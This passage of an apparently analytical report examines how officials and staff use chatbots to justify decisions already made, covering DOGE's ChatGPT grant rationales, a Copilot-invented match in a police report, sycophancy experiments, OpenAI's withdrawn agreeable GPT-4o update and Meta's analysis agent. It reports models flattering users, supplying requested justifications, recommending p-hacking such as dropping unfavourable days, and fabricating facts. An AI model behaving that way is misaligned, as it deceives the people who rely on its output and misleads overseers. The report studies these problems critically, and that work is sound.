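### The judge's guess and the government's excuse

To explain the poor quality of the rationales, McMahon wrote that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and had therefore supplied them. This would be sycophancy, but she inferred it from how little reasoning the answers contained rather than from a test of the model.

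She didn't report whether ChatGPT had access to Fox's earlier requests, and the explanation also depends on that. If Fox put each grant into a new conversation, and the service carried nothing over, ChatGPT couldn't have responded to the repetition. A vague question, an undefined term and a one-line answer could still have produced many of the same rationales. Both explanations may be partly right. To distinguish them, one could give the same model the same descriptions, each in a new conversation, and compare the answers with those from one long conversation. Experiments on sycophancy use similar comparisons.

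In court, the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". The judge rejected the argument and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and copied the answers word for word. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's "Yes". The judge held that when the government adopts an AI's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own.

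This is almost the opposite of borrowed authority. DOGE didn't mention ChatGPT when it gave the acting chairman its reasons, and the government brought it up only later, when it wanted something to blame. Responsibility had disappeared in a similar way in the transport meetings Dorren and Van Dooren described, but the court didn't allow that here.

McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not require it to pay out the money immediately. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that American courts normally use to judge whether an agency's reasons were adequate and genuine. The ruling therefore leaves open whether cancelling a grant for reasons that a chatbot wrote on request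 would be unlawful on that ground alone. Higher courts can review the ruling because it comes from a trial court.

### The fans who stayed away

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv. The city council was responsible for safety at the ground and took advice from a safety advisory group of council, police and other representatives. The police had by far the most influence. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the preliminary views of the national police inspectorate, which Cooke headed, based on 20 interviews and about 200 documents. The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) a month later.

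In September, West Midlands Police were still planning for the away fans to come. Cooke found that these early plans showed "a genuine desire" to accommodate them. The police knew the match would be difficult. They had reliable intelligence that some people in the area were calling on others to "arm themselves" beforehand.

On 1 October the force held a video call with Dutch commanders who had policed a match between Maccabi and Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The serious disorder around that match included violence by some Maccabi fans and antisemitic attacks on Maccabi fans. Nobody recorded the call. The British officer who took part made handwritten notes, turned them into an e-mail and then got rid of the notes. After the call, and after reading several official Dutch reports, the force came to oppose admitting the fans.

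The police gave the advisory group a spoken briefing on 7 October, and the next day the officer in overall command asked the group to review whether away supporters should attend. On 9 October the group's chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale" for keeping the fans out, because the proposal had faced some challenge. The commander replied by letter on 10 October. On 16 October, after another spoken briefing, the group decided that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets.

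The decision caused an uproar, and the prime minister publicly called it wrong. The group arranged to meet again on 24 October for what its chair described as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The police prepared a written report for this meeting with far more detail than their briefings, including the claim that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

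There was no such match. Someone from the force told the inspectorate that the claim came from a search with Copilot, a chatbot that Microsoft offers with its office software, and called the claim "an AI hallucination".

Cooke listed seven other errors in the report, all of which made the disorder in Amsterdam look worse or the Maccabi fans look more threatening. For example, the report claimed that fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". The Dutch police said that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, and that pro-Palestinian demonstrators had apparently thrown him in. The report also claimed that 5,000 officers had been deployed, but the Dutch commanders told the inspectorate that the number was 1,200. They remembered mentioning 5,000 to the British police when describing the number of officers at an Israeli match in Paris.

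The inspectorate concluded that the force had suffered from confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe whatever fits an existing view. This bias leads to mistakes that favour that view, whereas carelessness leads to mistakes in both directions. The inspectorate judged that the bias affected both how the police arrived at their recommendation and how strongly they argued for it.

It is harder to say how much Copilot contributed to the slant. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, but it didn't identify which ones. At least one of the errors was probably human, since somebody seems to have confused Amsterdam with Paris. The mention of a match against West Ham, as the inspectorate quotes it, gave no reason to ban anybody, but it made the report look more thorough. That may have helped,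 because people in Dorren and Van Dooren's meetings trusted studies partly for their detail.

Neither official account gives the text that officers typed into Copilot. The officers may have asked a neutral question and received a false answer, or asked for evidence that Maccabi's fans were dangerous. In the American case, a spreadsheet recorded Fox's prompt, so anyone can judge how slanted it was.

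### Before and after 16 October

The AI material in Birmingham appeared both before and after the formal decision:

| Date in 2025 | Step | Copilot material known so far |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | First spoken briefing to the advisory group | None |
| 10 October | Commander's letter giving reasons to keep the fans out | Some of the claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | Second spoken briefing, then the decision | None; the briefing left out the letter's errors |
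| 24 October | Written report for the group's reconsideration | The invented match and some false claims about the fans |

The invented match clearly came too late to influence the decision of 16 October. An officer may have run the search earlier, but there is no sign that the advisory group heard about the match before it received the written report. (The MPs date the document to 23 October, which makes no difference to the order.)

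The claims in the letter are harder to classify. They reached the advisory group's chair six days before the group decided, so for the group they were evidence. But the chair's message of 9 October referred to the police's existing preference for no away fans. On 8 October, after the Home Office asked about a possible ban, the national football policing unit told it that the "working assumption" was that no away fans would attend. The claims were therefore substantiating for the police, though possibly instrumental for the group.

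Copilot could also have influenced the police before they settled on a position, but neither account gives the date of the query about Amsterdam. Cooke thought the letter's errors would "of course" have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation on 16 October, even though the briefing that day didn't repeat them. His inference is reasonable, but it concerns the errors in general, and he didn't connect them to AI.

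Accurate information probably would not have changed the outcome much, at least for the advisory group. The inspectorate found the first spoken briefing broadly accurate, and the second left out the letter's errors and its lack of balance. The group voted for the ban straight after the second briefing. According to the Home Affairs Committee, the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. The inspectorate thought the police had made their case so forcefully that the members had little choice.

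The second meeting might have been a real chance to reverse the decision, since its chair had promised to look at everything afresh. If so, the written report could have affected the outcome. But the people who wrote it were defending a recommendation that the prime minister had just attacked, and the MPs concluded that the force had selected evidence "partially in order to justify the ban".

All of this could have happened without bad faith. Neither inquiry found evidence that there was a conspiracy or that antisemitism had motivated the ban, although the MPs couldn't rule out political pressure. The officers had good reason to expect trouble and quite possibly believed everything they wrote.

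The force also didn't give the public its full reasons. It emphasised how Maccabi's fans behaved and said little about the threat to them from people in Birmingham. It told the inspectorate that it had done this to avoid raising tension in the city. A better chatbot would have spared the force the embarrassment of the invented match, but it wouldn't have made the force more open about its reasons.

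### Three answers about AI

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, appeared before the MPs on 1 December. He attributed the invented match to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. At a second appearance on 6 January 2026, he told them that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. He had also told the inspectorate that nobody had used AI tools to prepare the report. On 12 January he wrote to the MPs that the match had come from Copilot.

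The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the chief constable hadn't meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him that officers had used Copilot. They had used it without authorisation and didn't at first tell their superiors. But others in the force knew by the time of the second hearing, and the MPs criticised the chief constable's "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He has since retired. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, announced an investigation in January 2026. The inspectorate warned in its letter that its views might change as more evidence arrived.

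### Reasons under someone else's name

In both cases, the people who needed convincing didn't know that AI was involved. The grant-holders received letters with the acting chairman's name at the bottom, which McMahon called a "fig leaf", and the members of the advisory group thought they were reading the work of the police. The authority came from people, so both cases fit the use of AI to produce reasons easily much better than the use of AI to lend authority to a decision.

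The saving in effort is easiest to see in the American case. Fox's ChatGPT spreadsheet had about 1,160 rows. A person who spent five minutes reading each description and writing a reason would have needed about 97 hours, or more than two working weeks. DOGE had less than three weeks between receiving the staff's ratings and sending the first letters, and Cavanaugh testified that it wanted to move quickly so that government employees couldn't stall. Without a chatbot, DOGE could still have cancelled the grants, but it would have struggled to write a separate reason for so many of them.

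In Birmingham the chatbot saved much less work, since checking whether Maccabi had played West Ham would have taken a few minutes. Copilot was convenient mainly because it gave an officer a specific, official-sounding claim without his having to find a source.

The chatbots' apparent authority may still have persuaded the people who used them. The officer who put the match into the report presumably believed Copilot. Fox agreed with several of ChatGPT's answers when lawyers read them to him, though he had his own reasons to agree and might have defended almost any "Yes". It is hard to tell from such testimony whether a person trusted the chatbot or didn't care whether it was right.

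Disclosure would probably have helped more in Birmingham than in Washington. If the written report had said that its list of past matches came from Copilot, somebody at the meeting might have looked up the West Ham match. In Washington, the acting chairman saw that some of the rationales were weak and objected to them without knowing where they came from, but his objections did no good because he didn't have the power to act on them.

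The rationales were easy to criticise. A Dutch colonial house plainly has little to do with diversity programmes, and anyone with a list of fixtures can find out that a match never happened. A more capable model might have written a plausible paragraph for each cancelled grant. The acting chairman would then have found much less to object to, although DOGE's reasons for cancelling the grants would have been the same.

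### How often this happens

These two cases show that officials have used chatbots in this way, but not how often. Both were hard to expose. In the American lawsuit, the government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none mentioned AI. After the judge ordered it to look again, it handed over about 3,700 more. In Birmingham, the truth came out only after a newspaper investigation, two parliamentary hearings and an inspection with access to the officers.

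The number of exposed cases depends on how many there are and what share of them comes to light. Two exposed cases would suggest about twenty in all if one in ten comes to light, and about twenty thousand if one in ten thousand does. Nobody knows the share, and it probably varies from place to place. Courts and parliaments can investigate public bodies, and they are most likely to do so when a decision has angered a lot of people. The insurance company in Leeds faces no comparable scrutiny, and its memo contains no obvious fabrication, such as an imaginary football match, that could expose it.

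The two cases also can't show whether AI has made the practice more common. Fox was compiling lists of grants he disliked before he turned to ChatGPT, and the police made some of their worst errors without any known help from Copilot. Measuring a change would require comparing similar decisions made with and without a chatbot, and counting the officials who dropped a plan after a chatbot gave them an unwelcome answer. Those officials rarely appear in court records, because nobody sues over a grant that the government decided not to cancel.

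## Which models users and buyers choose, and what they ask of them at work

Someone who wants support for a decision can look for an agreeable model or ask almost any model a leading question. If users generally prefer models that agree with them, developers have a commercial reason to supply such models, so a manager may end up with an agreeable chatbot even if she gives no thought to which one she uses.

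### Do people prefer a model that agrees?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Their 2025 preprint of the same title had reported two of them, with 1,604 people.

The first two experiments used quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants imagined themselves in that person's place and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

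Participants then rated the quality of the replies, their trust in the adviser's competence and integrity, and how likely they were to use it again for similar questions. The table shows an estimate of how many points approval added to each rating, on scales that run up to 7.

| Experiment | People | Quality | Trust in competence | Trust in integrity | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
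| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The preference is modest but consistent. In the live chats, approval raised people's stated likelihood of coming back by about 13%.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the approving version were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. If something similar happens at work, an agreeable model could turn a manager's leaning into a firm decision, and she would sincerely believe she had taken advice before making it.

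In their second experiment, which bears on borrowed authority, Cheng and colleagues told some readers that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the text was the same. Readers trusted the reply more and thought it was better when they were told a person had written it. But the effect of the reply's approval on their judgement of the quarrel did not differ significantly between the two labels. This fits the other mechanism, in which the reasons persuade people regardless of who seems to have written them. An AI label might still help with some audiences, because approval more strongly swayed readers who considered the adviser more objective.

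None of this quite shows that agreeable models win customers. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody chose between two, and the researchers recorded what people said they would do rather than whether they came back. There was also no neutral version. The alternative to approval in the live chats was a chatbot with instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "morally unacceptable", and many people would rather not talk to that again. (The researchers found that readers often took neutral replies as approval, which would have made a neutral version hard to interpret.)

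A manager deciding about an office may also want something different from a model than someone quarrelling with a flatmate does. She may be grateful for a warning about the lease penalty if she will have to answer for the first year's losses. If she only needs four pages for the board, she wants a model that follows instructions well, and it needn't flatter her.

### The agreeable update that OpenAI withdrew

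In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more agreeable, and withdrew it within days. The release gave OpenAI a chance to see how users react to such a model in ordinary use.

Chatbots are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a chatbot update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

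Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the users' approval. It sided with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, and encouraging anger and impulsive acts. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

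These users were acting as they normally would, so their reaction is in one way better evidence than a questionnaire, and it supports the same conclusion. But OpenAI didn't publish how many people took part in the trial or how much they preferred the new version, and it didn't separate the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the model shows that making a model too agreeable can also hurt its developer, at least when the flattery is obvious. A slight lean towards the user's view might never draw complaints, and OpenAI's checks missed even this large one. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to hold back models that behaved badly, even if users liked them.

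Feedback buttons also leave out people who rely on a document but didn't request it. Suppose the Leeds manager gives a thumbs-down to the mixed reply and a thumbs-up to the four-page case for closure. Both ratings are sincere, and a developer that trains on them will get a model that serves her better, but the board, which has to rely on the memo, can't rate it.

### What the American government wants from its models

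A company or ministry usually buys AI for many employees at once, so the person who signs the contract may not care about any particular answer. An organisation could still prefer a model whose answers generally suit it. The American government has publicly stated what kind of answers it wants, and people disagree about whether its rules prevent slanted models or encourage them.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, putting accuracy first and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model.

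The administration argues that some developers had already built an ideology into their products. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, and it presents the rule as the government's duty as a careful buyer rather than as regulation of the private market. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

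Critics thought the order would create the ideological bias it claimed to prevent. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that it would make companies conform to the administration's own ideology. The digital-rights group EFF objected that the order sought to "strong-arm" developers into changing their models. R Street's *Trump’s Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* also warns of overreach, though R Street, a market-oriented think tank, welcomed the government's wider AI plan.

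Both sides can find support in the order's text. Any buyer might reasonably refuse a model that gets history wrong, but the order names only one ideology as a dogma, and the president opposes it.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells agencies how to carry out the president's policies, followed with less pointed guidance in December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests that compare answers to paired political questions. The guidance exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless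 OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, then drafted a standard contract clause. According to the law firm Venable (2026), a June version would have barred contractors from deliberately embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" through training data, system prompts or other means. Contractors objected that they often sell models they didn't build. One industry coalition wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (quoted in K. Sophie Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

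The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it mostly drops the "unbiased AI principles" language. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. It may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. Critics worried about ideology therefore have less reason for concern in the wording than they had in 2025, but more in the discretion given to officials. Vendors that want to keep their contracts still have to guess what officials would count as bias.

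An official can comply with all these rules and still ask for a slanted analysis. The order exempts judgements that the user prompts, and GSA tests for ideological content that is "unsolicited". Some exception like this is necessary, because officials have legitimate reasons to ask for speeches and one-sided briefs. But even if the rules had existed in April 2025, they would hardly have changed what happened to the humanities grants. Fox asked ChatGPT whether each project related to DEI, so he had solicited any judgement about DEI in the reply.

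OMB also lists product features that an agency may want to ask about, such as adding instructions to the vendor's system prompt and comparing answers across several models. An agency could use the comparison to catch mistakes, or to find a model whose answer supports a decision the agency has already made.

None of these documents shows that an organisation has chosen a model for its conclusions. They set standards for buying models, but they don't record any purchase or refusal made because of a model's conclusions. Direct evidence might be a file showing that a department put the same policy question to three models and bought the only one that supported its policy. GSA's tests could produce such evidence if officials keep the results and outsiders can obtain them.

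### What Meta's staff asked for

The evidence is better on what employees ask for once they have a model. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that Meta built to help its staff with A/B tests of product changes. An agent is a language model that can operate other software as well as write replies. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get the new version of a product while others keep the old one. A difference between the groups is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

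Meta limited what the model could get wrong. The model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, but ordinary code calculates every figure it reports. When staff want a formal report, another program blocks it if a section is empty or if a table doesn't trace back to a real calculation. Meta's experts also restricted the model's reference material to documents they had checked, because the company's older documentation contained contradictions. Of the 97 sets of instructions that engineers wrote for particular jobs, 52 concern whether a result is trustworthy.

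Most requests were routine. Fetching and analysing results made up 45% of them, checking the health of an experiment 20%, and questions about what a measure means 15%. Meta had expected more demand for automated decisions.

The people running experiments wanted them to succeed, and some said so. One asked the agent whether there was "any 7-day period" in which the new version had a significant effect. Another had noticed that the result would become significant if one date were removed, and asked the agent to look for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". Such prompts occasionally worked. In "a number of sessions", the agent recommended techniques for p-hacking (trying or selecting analyses until one gives a statistically significant result), such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings.

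The agent can run each comparison in seconds, but every extra comparison raises the chance of finding an improvement that isn't real. Suppose a change to an app has no effect, and each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a significant improvement. If the experiment runs for four weeks and the employee checks each week separately, the chance of at least one "successful" week is 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 10%. If she also splits the users into five countries, she has 20 comparisons, and the chance rises to about 40%, assuming the comparisons are independent.

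Meta's safeguards don't address the problem of someone choosing a week for the result it gives, because the code will still calculate the effect for that week accurately and the table will trace back to a real calculation.

Removing a date can also be proper. In another case, the agent found in ten minutes that a measure double-counted some events on days when Meta rotated versions of an experiment. Anyone analysing that experiment should correct or drop those days, regardless of how that changes the result. The employee who asked for reasons to remove a date might have found a similar fault. But she looked only because the date was inconvenient, and she would probably have kept an equally faulty date if it had helped her.

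Her request is the closest of these to decision-based evidence making, since she had already reached the conclusion and wanted grounds for it. The search for a good week is less clear. An employee may badly want a feature to succeed but still drop it if no week looks good, in which case the analysis was instrumental, though poor. Daley and colleagues attribute the agent's behaviour to sycophancy, which other researchers have documented. This explanation is most convincing where the agent itself proposed leaving out the bad days. When an employee asks outright for the best week, the agent may just be following instructions, as with the Leeds manager's second request. An honest model should still add that the result proves very little.

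The paper gives no rate. "A number of sessions" could mean five or five hundred, and Daley and colleagues don't report how many they examined, how often the agent refused, or whether Meta launched anything based on such an analysis. Their breakdown of requests doesn't show the rate either, because it sorts them by task. A request for the best seven days would probably count as fetching results, along with thousands of innocent ones. Still, they are Meta employees describing a fault in their own product, and they thought it serious enough that the company now audits finished sessions for it.

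### What logs and surveys miss

Meta could learn about these requests because it keeps logs and the employees were candid. A more careful employee could work out privately that the week of 3 to 9 March looked best and then ask the agent for that week's results, which would look like any other data request in the log. She could also try her leading questions on a chatbot at home and ask only the last, neutral one at work. Once staff know the company reads their sessions, more of them will presumably hide their intentions, and the number of suspicious requests could fall without any change in how people make decisions.

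Logs also end at the reply, so they don't show whether the employee used it, what she told her colleagues, or whether a contrary answer would have stopped her. A log could show that the Leeds manager asked for "why closure is the right step", but not that she had already drafted the letter ending the lease. Someone would have to compare the time of her request with the date on the letter to establish that.

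It is hard to word a survey question that asks managers whether they use AI to justify decisions they have already made. Software companies have sold "decision support" for decades, and a manager who ticks a box saying that she uses AI "to support decisions" may mean that it helps her decide or that it helps her defend what she has decided. If the question is clearer, such as whether she has ever discarded an AI's answer because it went against her plan, she may give a polite but false answer.

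Researchers can get around the lie by asking managers only for a count, so that no individual has to admit anything. Half the managers see four harmless statements and say how many are true of them. The other half see the same list plus the embarrassing statement. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of managers have done the embarrassing thing. The method needs a large sample, and it works only if people recognise their own behaviour, which the forensic experts often failed to do. A manager who mistakenly believes that she asked for an assessment would leave the statement out of her count.

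## Experiments that vary the model and the prompt until the answer fits

Even if every model is honest, the Leeds manager can ask several of them a neutral question and keep the reply she likes best. This takes more work than asking "why closure is the right step", but the result is easier to defend because the prompt she keeps is neutral.

Logs and surveys can't show how much a person gains by varying the model and the prompt until the answer fits, because nobody knows what the models they didn't try would have replied. In an experiment, researchers can collect every reply and compare it with a known answer. Most such experiments concern data labelling, in which a model sorts thousands of texts into categories for a researcher to count.

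### Risk and feasibility

LLM hacking means reaching a false conclusion, by accident or on purpose, through the choice of language model, prompt or settings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and defined two ways to measure the problem. Both start from configurations, which are specific combinations of model, prompt and settings.

In slightly simplified notation, let C be a set of N reasonable configurations, t the true answer, and r(c) the answer that configuration c gives. Let L(c) equal 1 if r(c) differs from t, and 0 if it doesn't. The risk of LLM hacking is the average error over the reasonable configurations, which is also the chance that somebody who picks one at random gets a false conclusion:

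Risk = (1/N) × Σ L(c), summed over every c in C

The feasibility of a particular false answer w depends on whether at least one reasonable configuration gives it:

F(w) = 1 if r(c) = w for at least one c in C, and 0 otherwise

If nineteen of twenty configurations correctly find no difference between two groups and one finds a difference, the risk is only 5%, but F is 1 because at least one configuration gives the false answer. Someone who picks a configuration in good faith will probably get the correct answer, even though the false one can be found by trying enough configurations.

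LLM hacking changes the data itself, because the model's labels are the data. The researcher can still p-hack afterwards by changing how she analyses those labels.

### How often a false result was available

Baumann and colleagues took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, using texts that people had already labelled. One task was to label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They ran 18 models with at least five prompts per task and collected 13 million labels.

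They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each one with the human labels and again with each configuration's labels. If a configuration led to a different conclusion from the human labels, they counted it as wrong.

| False result | Average rate for GPT-4o | At least one configuration gives it |
|---|---|---|
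| Finding a difference where there is none | 26% | 94.4% |
| Missing a real difference | 32% | 98.1% |
| Reversing a real difference | 4% | 68.3% |

The middle column shows what happens by accident, and the last column shows what a determined person could achieve. The overall accidental risk, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Labelling the texts at random would have given 53%.

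Reviewers could not rule out wrong conclusions by requiring strong models. Even with only the seven strongest, at least one configuration showed a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and some configuration missed the real difference in 68.1% of the cases where there was one. For nearly every hypothesis, at least one configuration also gave the correct conclusion, so a researcher could often reach either a right or a wrong answer by choosing the configuration.

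These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because "no real difference" means only that the human labels showed no significant one. When the human result narrowly missed significance, the models' labels showed a difference up to about 70% of the time, and some of those differences may have been real. But the researchers tried only a handful of prompts per task, and a determined person could try more.

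### What another attempt is worth

If each configuration has a 10% chance of returning a wrong yes, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong yes among n configurations is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 41% for 5 configurations and 88% for 20.

Real configurations are not independent. A 10% error rate could mean that each configuration has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong on any question, or that they all go wrong on the same tenth of questions. In the second case, trying twenty configurations is no more likely to produce a wrong answer than trying one.

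For cases between full independence and complete agreement, suppose that with probability ρ all n configurations give the same answer, and that otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between any two answers is then ρ. If each configuration has a 10% chance of a wrong yes, the chance of at least one is 0.1ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Correlation | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
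| 0 | 41% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 49% |
| 0.75 | 18% | 29% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The results from Baumann and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many independent attempts a researcher gets by varying the model and the prompt. Their seven strongest models found false differences about 27% of the time on average. With at least five prompts for each model, a dishonest researcher would have had 35 or more attempts. If these had been independent, she would have failed to find a false difference for about one hypothesis in 70,000. She would actually have failed for 30% of them, so the 35 attempts were equivalent to about four independent ones. Adding the eleven weaker models, for at least 90 attempts in all, raised this to about eight.

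Configurations overlap so much partly because models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong, and that this happens more with more accurate models. As models improve, trying another one should therefore add less variety.

Even when models' mistakes are strongly correlated, a person may still have a choice of answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a majority vote of all 15 was less accurate than the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. A person shopping for an answer needs only one model to give it, not a majority. The correlation mainly limits which false answers she can get, because the models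 tend to make the same mistake.

### Do newer models still allow it?

The most capable model in the 2025 experiment was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The closest thing to a replication on recent models is *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026). They tested 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026, using 11 configurations, on two tasks with no real effect to find.

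In one task, the models had to say whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews, all from 2020, before public chatbots. In the other, they compared 100 pairs of consecutive days in food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories about half the time. Thomas and colleagues counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

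They found 23 hacks on the reviews, out of roughly 200 usable combinations of model and configuration, and none came from the five newest models. On the diaries they found 44 hacks out of roughly 180 usable combinations, and three of the four newest models with usable answers still produced hacks.

The diary result is weaker than it sounds. Only about 24% of the diary combinations reached 53%, while 100 coin tosses give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time. The researchers set this low threshold to detect small shifts. With 100 pairs, a result needed to reach about 59% to be statistically significant, and only two combinations did, both with the same model. Some of the configurations also contained biasing instructions, so not every hack came from neutral choices.

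When Thomas and colleagues tried each successful hack on the next model released, about 73% failed. On the diaries, this is roughly the rate expected by chance, since most configurations failed on any given model. On the reviews, hacks worked on the next model about twice as often as expected by chance, so successive models shared some weaknesses.

Setup still matters a lot when someone wants a percentage rather than a yes or no. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4, label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 designs that differed in ordinary ways, such as whether the model saw one tweet at a time or six. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. On average across the designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, and the older GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

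Repeating the same setup barely changed the labels, so a sceptic who reran the researcher's chosen model and prompt would get nearly the same figure and might conclude that it was sound.

Changing the model alters some findings more than others. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, reanalysed two published studies with eight models in place of the human labellers. In a trial of a literacy programme, all eight models showed an improvement in pupils' writing, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, against 0.44 with human graders. Someone choosing among these models could not have denied that the programme worked, but could have made it look about half as effective. In a study of Russian state television, the original researchers found that the broadcaster linked officials to good economic news more than to bad, but two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

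Human labellers also disagree with one another. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled texts from 14 political science studies and compared their labels with those of 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and the models disagreed mostly about texts on which the researchers also disagreed.

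This evidence suggests that some of the flexibility comes from ambiguous texts and vague instructions. A researcher could in principle have exploited that flexibility by hiring different students, though extra students, like consultants, cost money and remember the answers they gave.

### When the AI does the whole analysis

Besides labelling data, an agent can clean it, choose the statistical method and write the conclusion. Each step adds to the analytic flexibility, the range of defensible choices that can lead to different results from the same data. Groups of human researchers who analyse the same dataset independently often disagree for this reason.

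Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated that kind of study with agents built on four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They used three datasets, one each to study whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI help slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and decided everything else itself.

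The researchers ran 4,946 analyses. A separate AI auditor checked each record and rejected analyses with serious faults, such as invented results, which left 3,303. Even among these, the agents reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. For television news, they reached different conclusions about the direction of the effect.

The choice of model changed the conclusions substantially for red cards and programming, but only a little for television news. Some agents also had instructions to look for support, which changed the conclusions a good deal, so the full spread is wider than a user with a neutral prompt would see. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed even between runs with identical settings.

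Bertran and colleagues concluded that the main danger is the abundance of analyses. A reader who receives one competent analysis can't tell whether it was the only one run or was chosen from fifty.

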